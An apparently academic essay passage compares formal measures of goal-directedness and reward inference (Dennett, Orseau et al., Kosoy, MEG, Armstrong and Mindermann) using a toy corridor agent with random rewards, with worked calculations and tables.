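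*Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data science undermines Dennett's use of compression as a justification. On its reading, Dennett treats a high-level model as a compressed record of a system's detailed behaviour. A similar worry applies to goals. Nobody could recover the 100 numbers in the noisy reward list from "It seeks the exit", so that description is not a compressed copy of the list. It becomes one only when we add the exceptions, which people leave out when they name a goal.

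### A reward computed by a hash function

A hash function is a fixed procedure that turns any input into a string that looks random. Suppose the reward in each cell is the first eight bits of the hash of the cell's number. To someone walking through the corridor, this looks just like the unstructured reward. If the program that computes these rewards takes 8,000 bits, it is as long as the reward list for a corridor of 1,000 cells, but only a tenth as long as the list for a corridor of 10,000. The agent in the long corridor therefore has a goal by Campolo's test, although nobody watching it would see one.

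Dennett's definition allows for this because a pattern can be real without anyone finding it. He notes that a computer's "random" numbers come from a short subroutine, and that anyone given a description of the subroutine can generate the same digits.

Those who find this hard to accept might want to count running time as well as length. That doesn't help here, because a hash is quick to compute. What takes an impractical amount of time is working out the program from its output, at least if it depends on a secret key. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, therefore measure what an observer with limited computing time can learn. Among all probabilistic models $P$ that run within the time limit, they choose the one that minimises

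$$|P| + E[\log_2 1/P(X)]$$

Here $|P|$ is the length of the model's program, and they call its value for the chosen model "epiplexity". The second term, the average number of bits still needed to specify the data, measures how random the data seem to this observer.

Finzi and colleagues apply this to pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short secret seed of $k$ bits into $n$ bits that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from true randomness. Computer scientists believe such generators exist but haven't proved it. If they exist, their output has nearly $n$ bits of apparent randomness and nearly constant epiplexity for a polynomial-time observer, even though a fast program of about $k$ bits plus a constant can print it. A keyed hash that works as such a generator would therefore produce rewards with no pattern that anyone without the key could detect.

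Someone who has the key can calculate the reward in cell 101 before anyone builds that cell, and can predict whether the agent will move there. No one could do this if the rewards were independent random draws. Some familiar machines also have goals of this kind. We have no trouble saying that Bitcoin mining computers are looking for inputs whose hash falls below a certain number. The best reply to the hash case is therefore to accept that the agent has a goal, and to add that an observer without the program can't identify it.

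### Are human values too long to be goals?

Requiring a goal to fit into some fixed number of bits might wrongly imply that most people don't have one. People plainly have goals, but nobody has managed to write down everything they care about. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, expect human objectives to be too complicated to describe by hand.

The obvious reply is to measure the description's length relative to the size of the environment, as Campolo does. Michaud and colleagues expect the complexity of human objectives to stay constant or grow slowly, while the policies of more capable agents may become much more complex. They quote an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who imagines a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will arrive at the airport without being able to predict any particular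 turn. Naming the destination is shorter than listing the turns, and the difference grows with the length of the route. Similarly, even a very long description of someone's values could be short compared with a list of what that person would do in every possible situation.

The comparison has to cover the situations an agent could meet, not only the one it is in. A person locked in a bare room has very few possible actions, so if we compared her values only with that room, we would have to conclude that she lost her goals when she was locked in.

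Once we do that, arbitrary preferences can pass the test as well. Suppose 100 colours each have an arbitrary eight-bit value to the agent, and every cell is painted in one of them. An observer can see the colours but not their values. Listing the agent's preferences takes 800 bits, however long the corridor is. That is less than an arbitrary policy takes once the corridor reaches about 500 cells, and about a twentieth as much at 10,000 cells. The colour values are as random as the original cell rewards, but each colour recurs across many cells, whereas every cell in the original corridor needs its own number.

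So the relative test excludes rewards whose arbitrary content keeps growing with the world, but it allows a fixed stock of arbitrary tastes. Much of what people like could be of this kind, but whether all of it is depends on how they respond to new things. If someone's opinion of each new invention follows from what she already cares about, her values grow slowly. If every opinion were independent of the earlier ones, her values would grow like the random list. Michaud and colleagues state their view as an expectation and don't measure it.

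A two-part code, which splits a description into a rule and a remainder, suggests another reply. The description of the random list is long because of its remainder, while a description of human values may be long because the rule contains many principles that apply to many cases. On this account, having complicated values is quite different from having none. But nobody can calculate the split for a real person, and by Epstein's argument the result would depend on which models we allowed.

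### Goodman's "grue"

A rule can also be short in one language and long in another. In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the word "grue". It applies to anything examined before a certain future date if it is green, and to everything else if it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "Grue" seems more complicated than "green" because we need a date to define it, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

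In the corridor, let X mean cell 70 for the first million steps and cell 20 afterwards, and let Y mean cell 20 first and cell 70 afterwards. If we describe places by cell number, "go to X" takes two cell numbers and a time, or about 33 bits, while "go to cell 70" takes 6.6. For someone whose basic words are X and Y, "go to X" is the shorter instruction, and "go to cell 70" means "go to X for the first million steps and then to Y". Both instructions fit everything the agent does during the first million steps.

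Dennett rules out some contrived languages by requiring that a language be able to describe any picture. Sending the picture F as the single letter "F" seems to take far fewer than 900 bits, but a system that can name every possible 900-dot picture needs names of up to 900 bits. This requirement doesn't settle the case of X and Y, because that language can also describe everything and only reverses which of two instructions is shorter. The instructions differ in length by about 27 bits, far less than the hundreds of bits by which description lengths can vary between reasonable languages. Comparing them with the size of the environment doesn't help either, because in a long corridor both are short enough to count as goals.

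A better reply is based on what the agent can detect. To turn round after a million steps, it needs some way of keeping time, however we describe it, so a policy that depends only on the current cell can't follow X. This rules out many grue-like goals, but not those that use the same information as the ordinary goal, or less.

Michaud and colleagues found a goal of this sort in practice. They trained a network to predict rewards in a small grid where an agent receives 1 for reaching and covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. Computing the true reward requires comparing the pictures before and after a move. The network seemed to use only the second picture and to have learned to output 1 if no goal block was visible and 0 if one was. The two rules agreed in training because the block disappears from view exactly when the agent covers it. Both rules are short, and the wrong one needs less information.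 Michaud and colleagues told the rules apart by removing the goal block from the picture. The network's output was then close to 1, although the true reward was 0.

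## Is a goal a better explanation of the behaviour than a mechanism?

Counting the bits in a reward shows how long a goal would be, but not whether we need a goal to explain what the agent does, which is the question Daniel Dennett would have us ask. He describes three ways to predict what a system does: from the laws of physics and its physical make-up (the physical stance), from what its parts are for (the design stance), or by treating it as a rational agent whose beliefs and desires govern what it does (the intentional stance). We can try any of them on anything. The intentional stance is justified when it predicts the behaviour better than the alternatives, or with less work.

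*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict the parabolic path of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, for which the paper uses AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose policy network plays well even without looking ahead. A mechanical description of that network is mostly a long list of arbitrary-looking weights, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

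The far-sighted agent with random rewards is like the thermostat. If its best cell is cell 70, "it wants to be in cell 70" is no shorter than "step right below 70, step left above 70 and stay at 70". The same goes for the exit-seeker, so in a single corridor it is a borderline case too. (All corridor figures in this section are own calculations.)

### Fernandez's reply to Shah

Ronny Fernandez used a test like Dennett's to answer Shah's post *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez accepts that maximising some utility function does not make a system goal-directed, but thinks Shah misses a connection between the two. Fernandez's test is whether modelling the system as a maximiser is more efficient than modelling it as a mechanism.

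One meaning of "more efficient" here is that the prediction takes less time or effort. With a chess program's source code and enough paper, Fernandez could work out its next move by hand. But it is usually better to ask what one would do in the program's place to win, even if the answer is less accurate.

A goal can also be a better explanation because it gives a shorter description of the behaviour. Suppose Fernandez has to send someone a Python program that predicts the twitching robot's behaviour. One candidate prints "twitch" over and over. Another models the whole world, works out the consequences of every movement, and picks the movement that leads to whatever the robot's twitches cause. The second program is longer and predicts nothing more. Fernandez concludes that a system's behaviour is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it does so by modelling the system as a maximiser.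 The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, but only up to an additive constant.

Shah replied that this explains how people think about goals but proves too much as an argument about AI risk. Many people without technical training have no better model of a laptop than that it is pursuing some goal, yet they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world.

In a single corridor, Fernandez's test gives no clear answer for the random rewards, because by its standard neither the far-sighted agent nor the exit-seeker has a goal. The line of Python that prints 69 Rs, an S and 30 Ls predicts both agents completely without maximising anything. A program that stores 100 rewards and plans a route would be much longer, so the mechanism is the better explanation for both.

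The result changes if the program has to predict the agent in many layouts. Shuffling the cells makes the old string of moves useless, and a program that finds a route to cell 70 is shorter than one that stores a new string for every layout. The shorter program describes the agent as pursuing cell 70, though not the reward list it was trained on. In the ring-shaped layouts, where the choice of route can depend on the rewards along the way, the shortest program may include the list itself. Like Campolo's argument, Fernandez's test therefore requires deciding which situations to cover.

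### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a probability. The observer sees a system's inputs $x$ and its outputs $y$, and considers two classes of explanation. A device is a direct rule from past inputs and outputs to the next output. An agent is a utility function together with the assumption that the system usually chooses the best action for it. The observer starts with a 50% probability for each class, and Bayes' rule gives

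$$P(\text{agent} \mid y, x) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$$

where

$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x), \qquad M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x)$$

$M_d$ is the average probability that the devices assign to the observed outputs, with weights $w_d$. $M_g$ is the corresponding average for the agents, and $\pi_u$ is the policy of an agent with utility function $u$. This agent takes a best action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action with probability $\varepsilon$. The calculation averages over all values of $\varepsilon$, so a system that sometimes fails to take a best action can still count as an agent.

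In the theoretical version, simpler explanations get more weight. A device whose program is $\ell$ bits long has weight $2^{-\ell}$, and utility functions can be weighted in the same way.

Orseau and colleagues tested a smaller version in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent class contained four equally weighted goals, one for reaching each balloon. A device's next move depended only on its last move and what was directly in front of it, such as a wall, an empty cell or a red balloon. These inputs have 24 possible combinations, so there are $4^{24}$, or about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$, deterministic devices. The researchers then moved a triangle along chosen paths and calculated how well each class predicted the moves. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so lower scores mean better predictions.

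| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Following walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Towards one balloon, then towards another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

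For the path that changes direction, the researchers allowed agents to switch goals occasionally. Without goal switching, the agent score is 92.1, and the device is the better explanation.

The results match intuition, but the probability doesn't measure how well either class explains the behaviour. The random path is classified as a device with a probability of 92%, but only because the agent class explains it even worse. A model that guessed each of the four moves with equal probability would score 138.6, better than either class.

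The result also depends on which goals were listed. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that someone might describe the wall-following path as "it wants to avoid walls", but the four goals did not include that one. An agent heading for an unmarked square would probably do badly for the same reason. All four goals were patterned, so the experiment did not test arbitrary rewards.

We can run the same calculation in the corridor if we give the agent class 100 goals, one for reaching each cell. All inner cells look alike, so we can let the devices react only to their last move. Suppose the far-sighted agent has just stepped right into cell 12, walks on to cell 70 and stays there for ten steps. The device score is 15.6 and the agent score is 8.8, so the probability that it is an agent is 99.9%. If we first see the same agent at rest in cell 70, where it stays for ten steps, the scores are 4.2 and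 6.9. The probability is then only 6%, because an agent that has already reached its goal behaves like an object that never moves.

A myopic agent usually stops within a step or two, so the observer has little evidence for judging whether it is an agent. If it then stays still for ten steps, the probability that it is an agent is 6% if it took no steps before stopping, 36% if it took one and 56% if it took two.

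None of these figures depends on whether the agent's reward was patterned. An agent that seeks exits would produce the same moves and the same probabilities if there were an unmarked exit in cell 70.

One might expect the simplicity weights to tell the two apart. A single reward list of 800 bits has a weight of $2^{-800}$, while "1 in cell 70, 0 elsewhere" has a weight of about $2^{-6.6}$, if we leave out the constants. But $M_g$ adds up the weights of all the rewards that explain the behaviour. About one in 100 of the $2^{800}$ possible lists has its highest number in cell 70, and a sufficiently far-sighted agent trained on any of those lists would follow the same policy. Together their weight is

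$$\frac{2^{800}}{100} \times 2^{-800} = \frac{1}{100} \approx 2^{-6.6}$$

which is the same as the weight of the short reward. So an arbitrary reward doesn't count against the agent in this sum. What counts is whether many rewards, or one simple reward, would produce the behaviour. If the devices are random lookup tables and the utilities are random rewards, the odds in favour of "agent" equal Xu and Rivera's ratio $G$.

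If the device class contains every computable program, it also contains programs that plan. Any agent can then be redescribed as a device by adding an interpreter that turns goals into actions. The evidence for "agent" over "device" can therefore never exceed the length of that interpreter, however long we watch. In the corridor, even the interpreter is unnecessary, because the rule "move right below 70 and left above it" already produces the behaviour.

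Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for running time, which would heavily penalise a planner written as a device. But their scheme doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so this change may make everything look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty on the utility function's length, with weights of $2^{-2\ell(u)}$ instead of $2^{-\ell(u)}$.

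Counting the reward's description length twice changes the result for random rewards. All the reward lists that rank cell 70 highest now have a combined weight of only about $2^{-807}$, while "reach cell 70" still has about $2^{-13}$. Only that short goal can now justify calling the far-sighted agent an agent, and it competes with an equally short mechanical rule. The case for the myopic agent is weaker. A reward cannot be much shorter than the policy it produces, since anyone who knows the reward can work out the policy. Counting the reward's length twice therefore makes the list of moves the shorter explanation in any long corridor.

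### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, also wanted to rule out utility functions that simply reward whatever the policy does. Requiring the policy to be much more complex than the goal doesn't work well, because "the optimal policy for this goal and these beliefs" is itself a description of the policy. The policy's description therefore can't be much longer than the descriptions of the goal and the beliefs combined.

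Her definition looks at the policy's competitors instead. A policy $\pi$ has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$, where $g$ is positive, if there is a utility function $U$ and a prior $\zeta$ (the agent's beliefs about its environment) such that every policy $\pi'$ satisfies

$$E_{\zeta\pi'}[U] \ge E_{\zeta\pi}[U] \;\Rightarrow\; K(\pi') \ge D_{KL}(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta) + K(U) + g$$

Here $K$ is description length, and $\zeta_0$ is the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. The divergence $D_{KL}(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta)$ measures how much extra information the agent's beliefs contain. Any policy that does at least as well as $\pi$ takes at least $g$ more bits to describe than the goal and the beliefs together. A high $g$ means the agent's performance is hard to match with a short program, even though its goal is easy to state.

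A reward that copies the policy's moves does not count as a goal under this definition, because $K(U)$ is then about as large as $K(\pi)$. A participant in the discussion objected that one could wrap any policy in such a reward with hardly any overhead. Kosoy answered that this is exactly why such a reward does not count, since a reward has to be much simpler than the policy.

The definition can't give our corridor agents high scores, however. Every policy does at least as well as itself, so we can put $\pi$ in the place of $\pi'$, which gives

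$$g \le K(\pi) - K(U) - D_{KL}(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta)$$

Under Kosoy's definition, an agent's goal-directed intelligence is at most the description length of its policy. For the exit-seeker and the far-sighted agent, that is 6.6 bits plus a constant. Campolo takes a short policy description as a sign of a goal, but under Kosoy's definition a short description means that the agent's goal-directed intelligence must be low.

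The two proposals are more compatible once running time counts. Kosoy's bounded version replaces $K$ with a combined measure of the program's length, the memory it needs and the logarithm of the time it takes. Time and memory count both for preparing the policy and for running it, and the weight on each resource is adjustable. A chess player that has to move quickly can then score high on this measure even though "win at chess" scores low. In the corridor, the change hardly helps because finding the best cell takes so little computation.

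To see how such a measure treats random rewards, we can simplify it. Suppose all of the corridor's $N = 2.3 \times 10^{47}$ policies are equally likely in advance, and the agent knows the layout, so the beliefs cost nothing. Let $n$ be the number of policies that do at least as well as the agent's policy by the utility function $U$, averaged over all starting cells. The agent's credit for that utility function is

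$$\log_2\frac{N}{n} - L(U)$$

where $L(U)$ is the number of bits needed to state $U$. The first term measures how hard it would be to do as well by luck. This is a simplification for the corridor and not Kosoy's own formula, though Kosoy points out that, for a fixed goal and fixed beliefs, her measure is essentially optimisation power in the sense of Eliezer Yudkowsky, which also asks how small a share of the possibilities does as well.

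Suppose again that cell 70 has the highest reward, and that the far-sighted agent's policy is the only optimal one.

| Utility function | Bits earned | Bits to state it | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 random training rewards | 157 | 800 | −643 |
| 1 for each move the agent makes | 157 | 157 | 0 |
| 1 in cell 70, 0 elsewhere | 157 | 6.6 | 151 |

The definition requires only that some utility function explain the behaviour, so the agent's score is 151 bits. That is its score for "reach cell 70", while its score for the reward it was trained on is zero. A longer corridor widens the gap.

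If the measure covers many shuffled layouts, the list gets credit, again from the sixth layout on. "Reach cell 70" still gets more, except where the agent's route depends on the rewards along the way.

A random lookup table is unlikely to earn much credit. For any fixed utility function, the probability that it earns $s$ bits or more is at most $2^{-s}$. Summing over all utility functions and accounting for their lengths gives a probability of at most $2^{-t}$ that it earns a credit of $t$ bits or more. Fewer than one random table in a million therefore scores 20 bits or more. Kosoy expected a similar result for the full definition, which would mean that intelligence rarely arises by chance.

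The myopic agent also gets credit in the simplified version. Its policy takes between 52 and 103 bits to specify on average, and we can replace its training list with a shorter reward that produces the same moves. That leaves a credit of roughly 54 to 105 bits. But this credit, like the 151 bits, comes from treating all policies as equally likely. Under the original definition, short programs are rival explanations of the behaviour, and very little of the credit remains.

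### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also begins with Dennett, but does not penalise a goal for its length. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict an agent's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

The assumption "it pursues $U$" does not yet say how well the agent does so. For each level of expected utility that is attainable, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. If the agent makes only one decision, these policies have the form

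$$q(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta E[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta E[U \mid d', s]}}$$

where $d$ is the decision, $s$ is the situation and $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent picks better options. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the optimal policy. MEG uses whichever of these model policies predicts the agent best. If there are $m$ options at each decision,

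$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_q \, E_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \left(\ln q(d_t \mid s_t) - \ln\tfrac{1}{m}\right)\right]$$

The first example in "Measuring Goal-Directedness" is a mouse with a piece of cheese on its left or its right. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model, with $\beta = \ln 2$, also predicts 80%. Its average log probability is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2$, or −0.50, while random guessing gives $\ln \tfrac{1}{2}$, or −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A mouse that always gets the cheese is perfectly predictable and has a MEG of 0.69. So does one that always avoids it, because $\beta$ can be negative.

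MEG is never below zero. It is zero if the agent acts at random or if its decisions can't affect $U$. The maximum is the sum of $\ln m$ over all decisions, and a policy reaches it if it is the only optimal policy for $U$. Multiplying $U$ by two or adding a constant to it doesn't change MEG.

These bounds settle the case of the random rewards. An inner cell of the corridor offers three moves, so each decision there adds at most $\ln 3$, or 1.10, to the score. If the far-sighted agent makes 100 decisions in inner cells that still affect the total reward, and each has a unique best move, its score is 110, the maximum. The exit-seeker's score is the same. The formula does not include the 800 bits of the reward list.

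#### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent one square further up than its move would take it. The goal gives 10 points, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

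Each policy has two scores. The known-utility score uses the environment's own reward. The unknown-utility score uses a small neural network to search for the reward on squares that makes the policy most predictable.

In one experiment, the agent took random actions with a probability that ranged from 10% to 90%. The known-utility and unknown-utility scores both fell towards zero as this probability rose. At 10%, the known-utility score was 2.4 and the unknown-utility score was 26.1. At 50%, they were 0.20 and 2.9.

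At 10%, the flexible reward predicted the policy far better than the environment's reward did, even though the policy was built from the environment's reward. A likely reason is that MEG's model policies make mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than mistakes that lose little, while this agent made both equally often. The flexible reward could be adjusted more closely to fit that behaviour.

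In the other experiment, the policies were optimal but the task became easier, as the goal region grew from one square to four.

| Goal squares | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues say the known-utility score falls because more policies do well when the task is easy, so success is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. The score rises slightly again at four squares. The unknown-utility score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a reward on those squares alone predicts its path better than its actual reward does. With one goal square, the unknown-utility score should be at least as high as the known-utility score if the network can represent the true reward. It was lower, which fits the researchers' warning that the search may miss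 the best reward and so gives only a lower bound.

Something similar happens with random rewards. A search over all reward functions over cells would not necessarily recover the 100 numbers used in training, because a reward of 1 in cell 70 and 0 elsewhere predicts the far-sighted agent's behaviour equally well. MEG can show that the agent behaves as if it had a goal, but not that the goal is the reward used in training.

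#### Which variables may a goal depend on?

MEG has no penalty for length, so it needs another way to rule out Shah's reward for every move that the policy prescribes. MacDermott and colleagues let the observer choose which variables the utility may depend on, and they leave out the agent's actions. They mention a penalty on complex utility functions as an alternative. If the utility may depend on actions and the class of utilities is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. They therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would reveal little.

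In the corridor, we can let the utility depend on the cell but not on the move. This allows the random rewards, however long the list, but rules out the reward copied from the moves, even if the policy is as simple as "always step right". If we instead let the utility depend only on whether the agent is at the exit, an agent that settles in cell 20 would score low when the exit is in cell 70. Both choices are reasonable, but they give the same agent different scores.

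When the utility depends on cells, many lookup tables still get the maximum MEG. Suppose the agent always starts in cell 50 and follows a table of random moves. In two cases out of three, it stays there or walks straight to another cell and stops for good. A reward of 1 in the cell where it stops makes its path uniquely optimal, so its MEG is the maximum. In the remaining cases, it ends up moving back and forth between two cells. Predictions based on a reward for cells can't be more than 50% accurate for these moves, which limits the score to $\ln 1.5$, or 0.41, per move.

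The agent's other 50 or more moves matter only if the starting cell is random, because otherwise it never reaches the cells where it would make them. With a random start, at most one table in 3.6 trillion can reach the maximum, because the others break one of the two restrictions on rewards that depend only on cells. The far-sighted agent with random rewards still reaches the maximum.

MEG measures how well a utility function predicts behaviour in the situations that actually occur, so two almost identical policies can have very different scores if a single early move leads them into different situations. MacDermott and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that interventions might separate true goals from ones that happen to fit the observed behaviour.

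*Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, defines an agent as a system that would adapt if its actions affected the world differently. A rock in a pipe may happen to be the ideal size for reducing the flow of water, but it is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. Whatever the length of its reward function, the agent with random rewards meets this definition if it replans, or if engineers retrain it, when someone rearranges the cells. A stored string of 100 moves does not meet it, even if the moves lead to the exit.

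MacDermott and colleagues object that this method requires someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms". In their mouse example, the method finds an agent if the model includes such labels and none if it doesn't, although the two models describe the same mouse.

### How many goals fit one policy?

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask which goals an observer may attribute to a system. They call the attribution of a goal permissible if the system's policy is optimal for that goal. They assume the observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, so no part of the policy is hidden.

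In this framework, a theorist attributes a goal and beliefs to an agent together, by specifying an environment with a success signal that the agent does not see. The agent tries to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once. The environment represents what the theorist thinks the agent "believes", so it may differ from the real one.

At least three attributions are permissible for the far-sighted agent that walks to cell 70 (I constructed these myself). In all of them, the agent has correct beliefs about the corridor's layout.

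- Success can occur only in cell 70, with a small chance at each step the agent spends there. Every step also carries a fixed risk that success becomes impossible for good, so the agent has to hurry.
- Success can occur in any cell, with a very small chance proportional to the cell's random reward. The fixed risk at each step now plays the part of the discount factor.
- Any move that differs from the agent's actual policy makes success impossible for good.

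The last of these works for any policy. McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some attribution, and that no policy with genuinely random choices is. They call this a kind of no-go theorem for attempts to recognise agents by some special feature of their behaviour, and mention Orseau and colleagues' approach as one that has to overcome it.

Orseau and colleagues have an answer, but it depends on how they weight the possible explanations. A simplicity prior gives little weight to the attribution "any other move ruins everything", because that attribution contains the whole policy and so is at least about as long as the policy itself. McGregor and colleagues have no such prior and call this a crucial gap in their work. Dennett held that the intentional stance is more productive for some systems than for others, but McGregor and colleagues' framework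 can't rank one permissible attribution above another. They suspect that the answer lies in bounded rationality, meaning limits on an agent's memory and computation.

The framework does impose consistency over time. If an attribution is permissible when the agent is in cell 12, an updated version is permissible when it has reached cell 40. Further moves matter only if the agent has not yet succeeded, so the update assumes this, even though the agent can't know it. But every permissible attribution has an update of this kind, so consistency doesn't rule out the random reward list.

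### Where the measures disagree

Nearly every measure gives a different result for the agent with random rewards, although nobody disputes what the agent does. Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative, and Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency depends on a frame of reference. In the corridor, the measures disagree because they compare different explanations and penalise them differently.

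| Measure | Far-sighted agent, random rewards | Myopic agent, random rewards | Assumption that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandez's shortest program | No goal in one corridor, but a goal across many layouts | The same, but with more of the reward needed | Which situations the program has to predict |
| Orseau and colleagues, with the gridworld rules | Agent after a long walk, device if it starts at rest | 6% to 56% likely to be an agent after a short walk | "Reach this cell" is on the list of goals, and devices react only to their last move |
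| Orseau and colleagues, with a doubled penalty | Borderline | Device in a long corridor | Each bit of a goal costs twice as much as a bit of mechanism |
| Kosoy, original definition | At most the length of a very short policy | Almost nothing | Short programs are cheap competitors |
| Kosoy, simplified | 151 bits for "reach cell 70", none for the training list | About 54 to 105 bits for a shortened reward | All policies are equally likely in advance |
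| MacDermott and colleagues | Maximum | Maximum from a fixed start, for "reach this cell" | A goal may be any reward on cells, however long |
| *Discovering Agents* | Agent if it adapts when the corridor changes | The same | Someone has to say which changes count |
| McGregor and colleagues | The random list and many other goals are permissible | The same | Nothing ranks one permissible goal above another |

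## Can behaviour settle the goal, or must one look inside the trained agent?

The measures compared so far work mainly from behaviour, and more observation wouldn't obviously settle their disagreements. Suppose we knew the corridor agent's entire policy, including its move in cells it never visits. Those moves depend both on what the agent values and on how well it pursues it, and the policy shows only the combined result. If a man walks past a restaurant he says he loves, he may have gone off the food, or he may have missed the sign. (All corridor figures in this section are own calculations.)

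### One policy, many splits

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an AI system could learn a person's preferences by watching them act. They describe the person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and $p$ is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. A pair fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

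Any reward function can be paired with a planner (a rule that turns rewards into policies) to produce the agent's policy $\pi$, because the planner can ignore the reward and always output $\pi$. An assistant that knows only the policy therefore can't rule out any reward. Whatever the assistant does, there is a reward for which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

The obvious remedy seems to be Occam's razor, which favours the pair with the shortest description among those that fit. The table below lists six pairs that fit the far-sighted corridor agent whose best cell is cell 70. The last column leaves out the fixed code that each planner needs.

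| Planner | Reward | Bits to state |
|---|---|---|
| Collects as much as possible over time | The 100 training numbers | 800 |
| Collects as little as possible over time | The training numbers with minus signs | 800 |
| Collects as much as possible over time | 1 in cell 70, 0 elsewhere | 6.6 |
| Goes to cell 70 whatever the reward is | 0 everywhere | 6.6 |
| Picks the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move that the policy prescribes | 6.6 |
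| Picks the move with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move that the policy prescribes | 6.6 |

All six pairs produce the same 100 moves, but they imply different things about what would be good for the agent. If it maximises the training numbers, it is best off in cell 70. If it minimises the negated numbers, cell 70 is the worst place for it. If it goes there whatever the reward is, it may not care at all.

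Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs in the table "degenerate" and prove that every policy has such pairs close to the minimum length. Applying the planner to the reward in a fitting pair gives the policy, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than the policy's shortest description. A pair whose planner ignores the reward comes close to that minimum because it contains little besides the policy, and so does a pair whose reward copies the policy's moves. Flipping the signs of both planner and reward in any fitting pair gives another fitting pair that is only slightly longer.

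For people, Armstrong and Mindermann can only conjecture that the sensible split is longer than the degenerate ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A sensible split has to specify how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. In the corridor, we can count that the training reward takes about 793 more bits than the degenerate pairs, so a search for the shortest pair would never return it. For an agent trained to reach an unmarked exit in cell 70, the true reward is among the shortest, but it only ties with the degenerate pairs.

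Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because a planner that ignores the reward runs as fast as the policy itself. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex. That excludes the three degenerate pairs, but we could still combine two of them, for example with a reward that copies the moves in even-numbered cells and a planner that ignores the reward in odd-numbered ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply these.

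### A known planner and many layouts

The usual assumption that the agent is optimal fixes the planner, but behaviour in a single corridor still reveals little about the reward function. An observer who watches a far-sighted agent settle in cell 70 learns only 6.6 of the 800 bits in the list of rewards.

Watching an agent in varied environments reveals much more about its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann accept an earlier result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that an optimal agent's behaviour under all possible dynamics determines its reward, except for scale and an added constant. Doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each doesn't change which behaviour is optimal.

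We can use lotteries to do this for the corridor. Give a myopic agent two doors. One leads to cell 42, and the other leads to the best cell with probability $p$ and to the worst cell otherwise. Its choice shows whether cell 42's reward is above or below the lottery's average. If we choose $p$ to halve the remaining interval each time, eight choices determine cell 42's reward to within 1/256 of the range. Doing the same for all 98 cells other than the best and the worst takes 784 choices. No scheme could use many fewer, because a choice between two doors reveals at most one bit. If we knew instead that exactly one cell had a reward, seven choices would find it.

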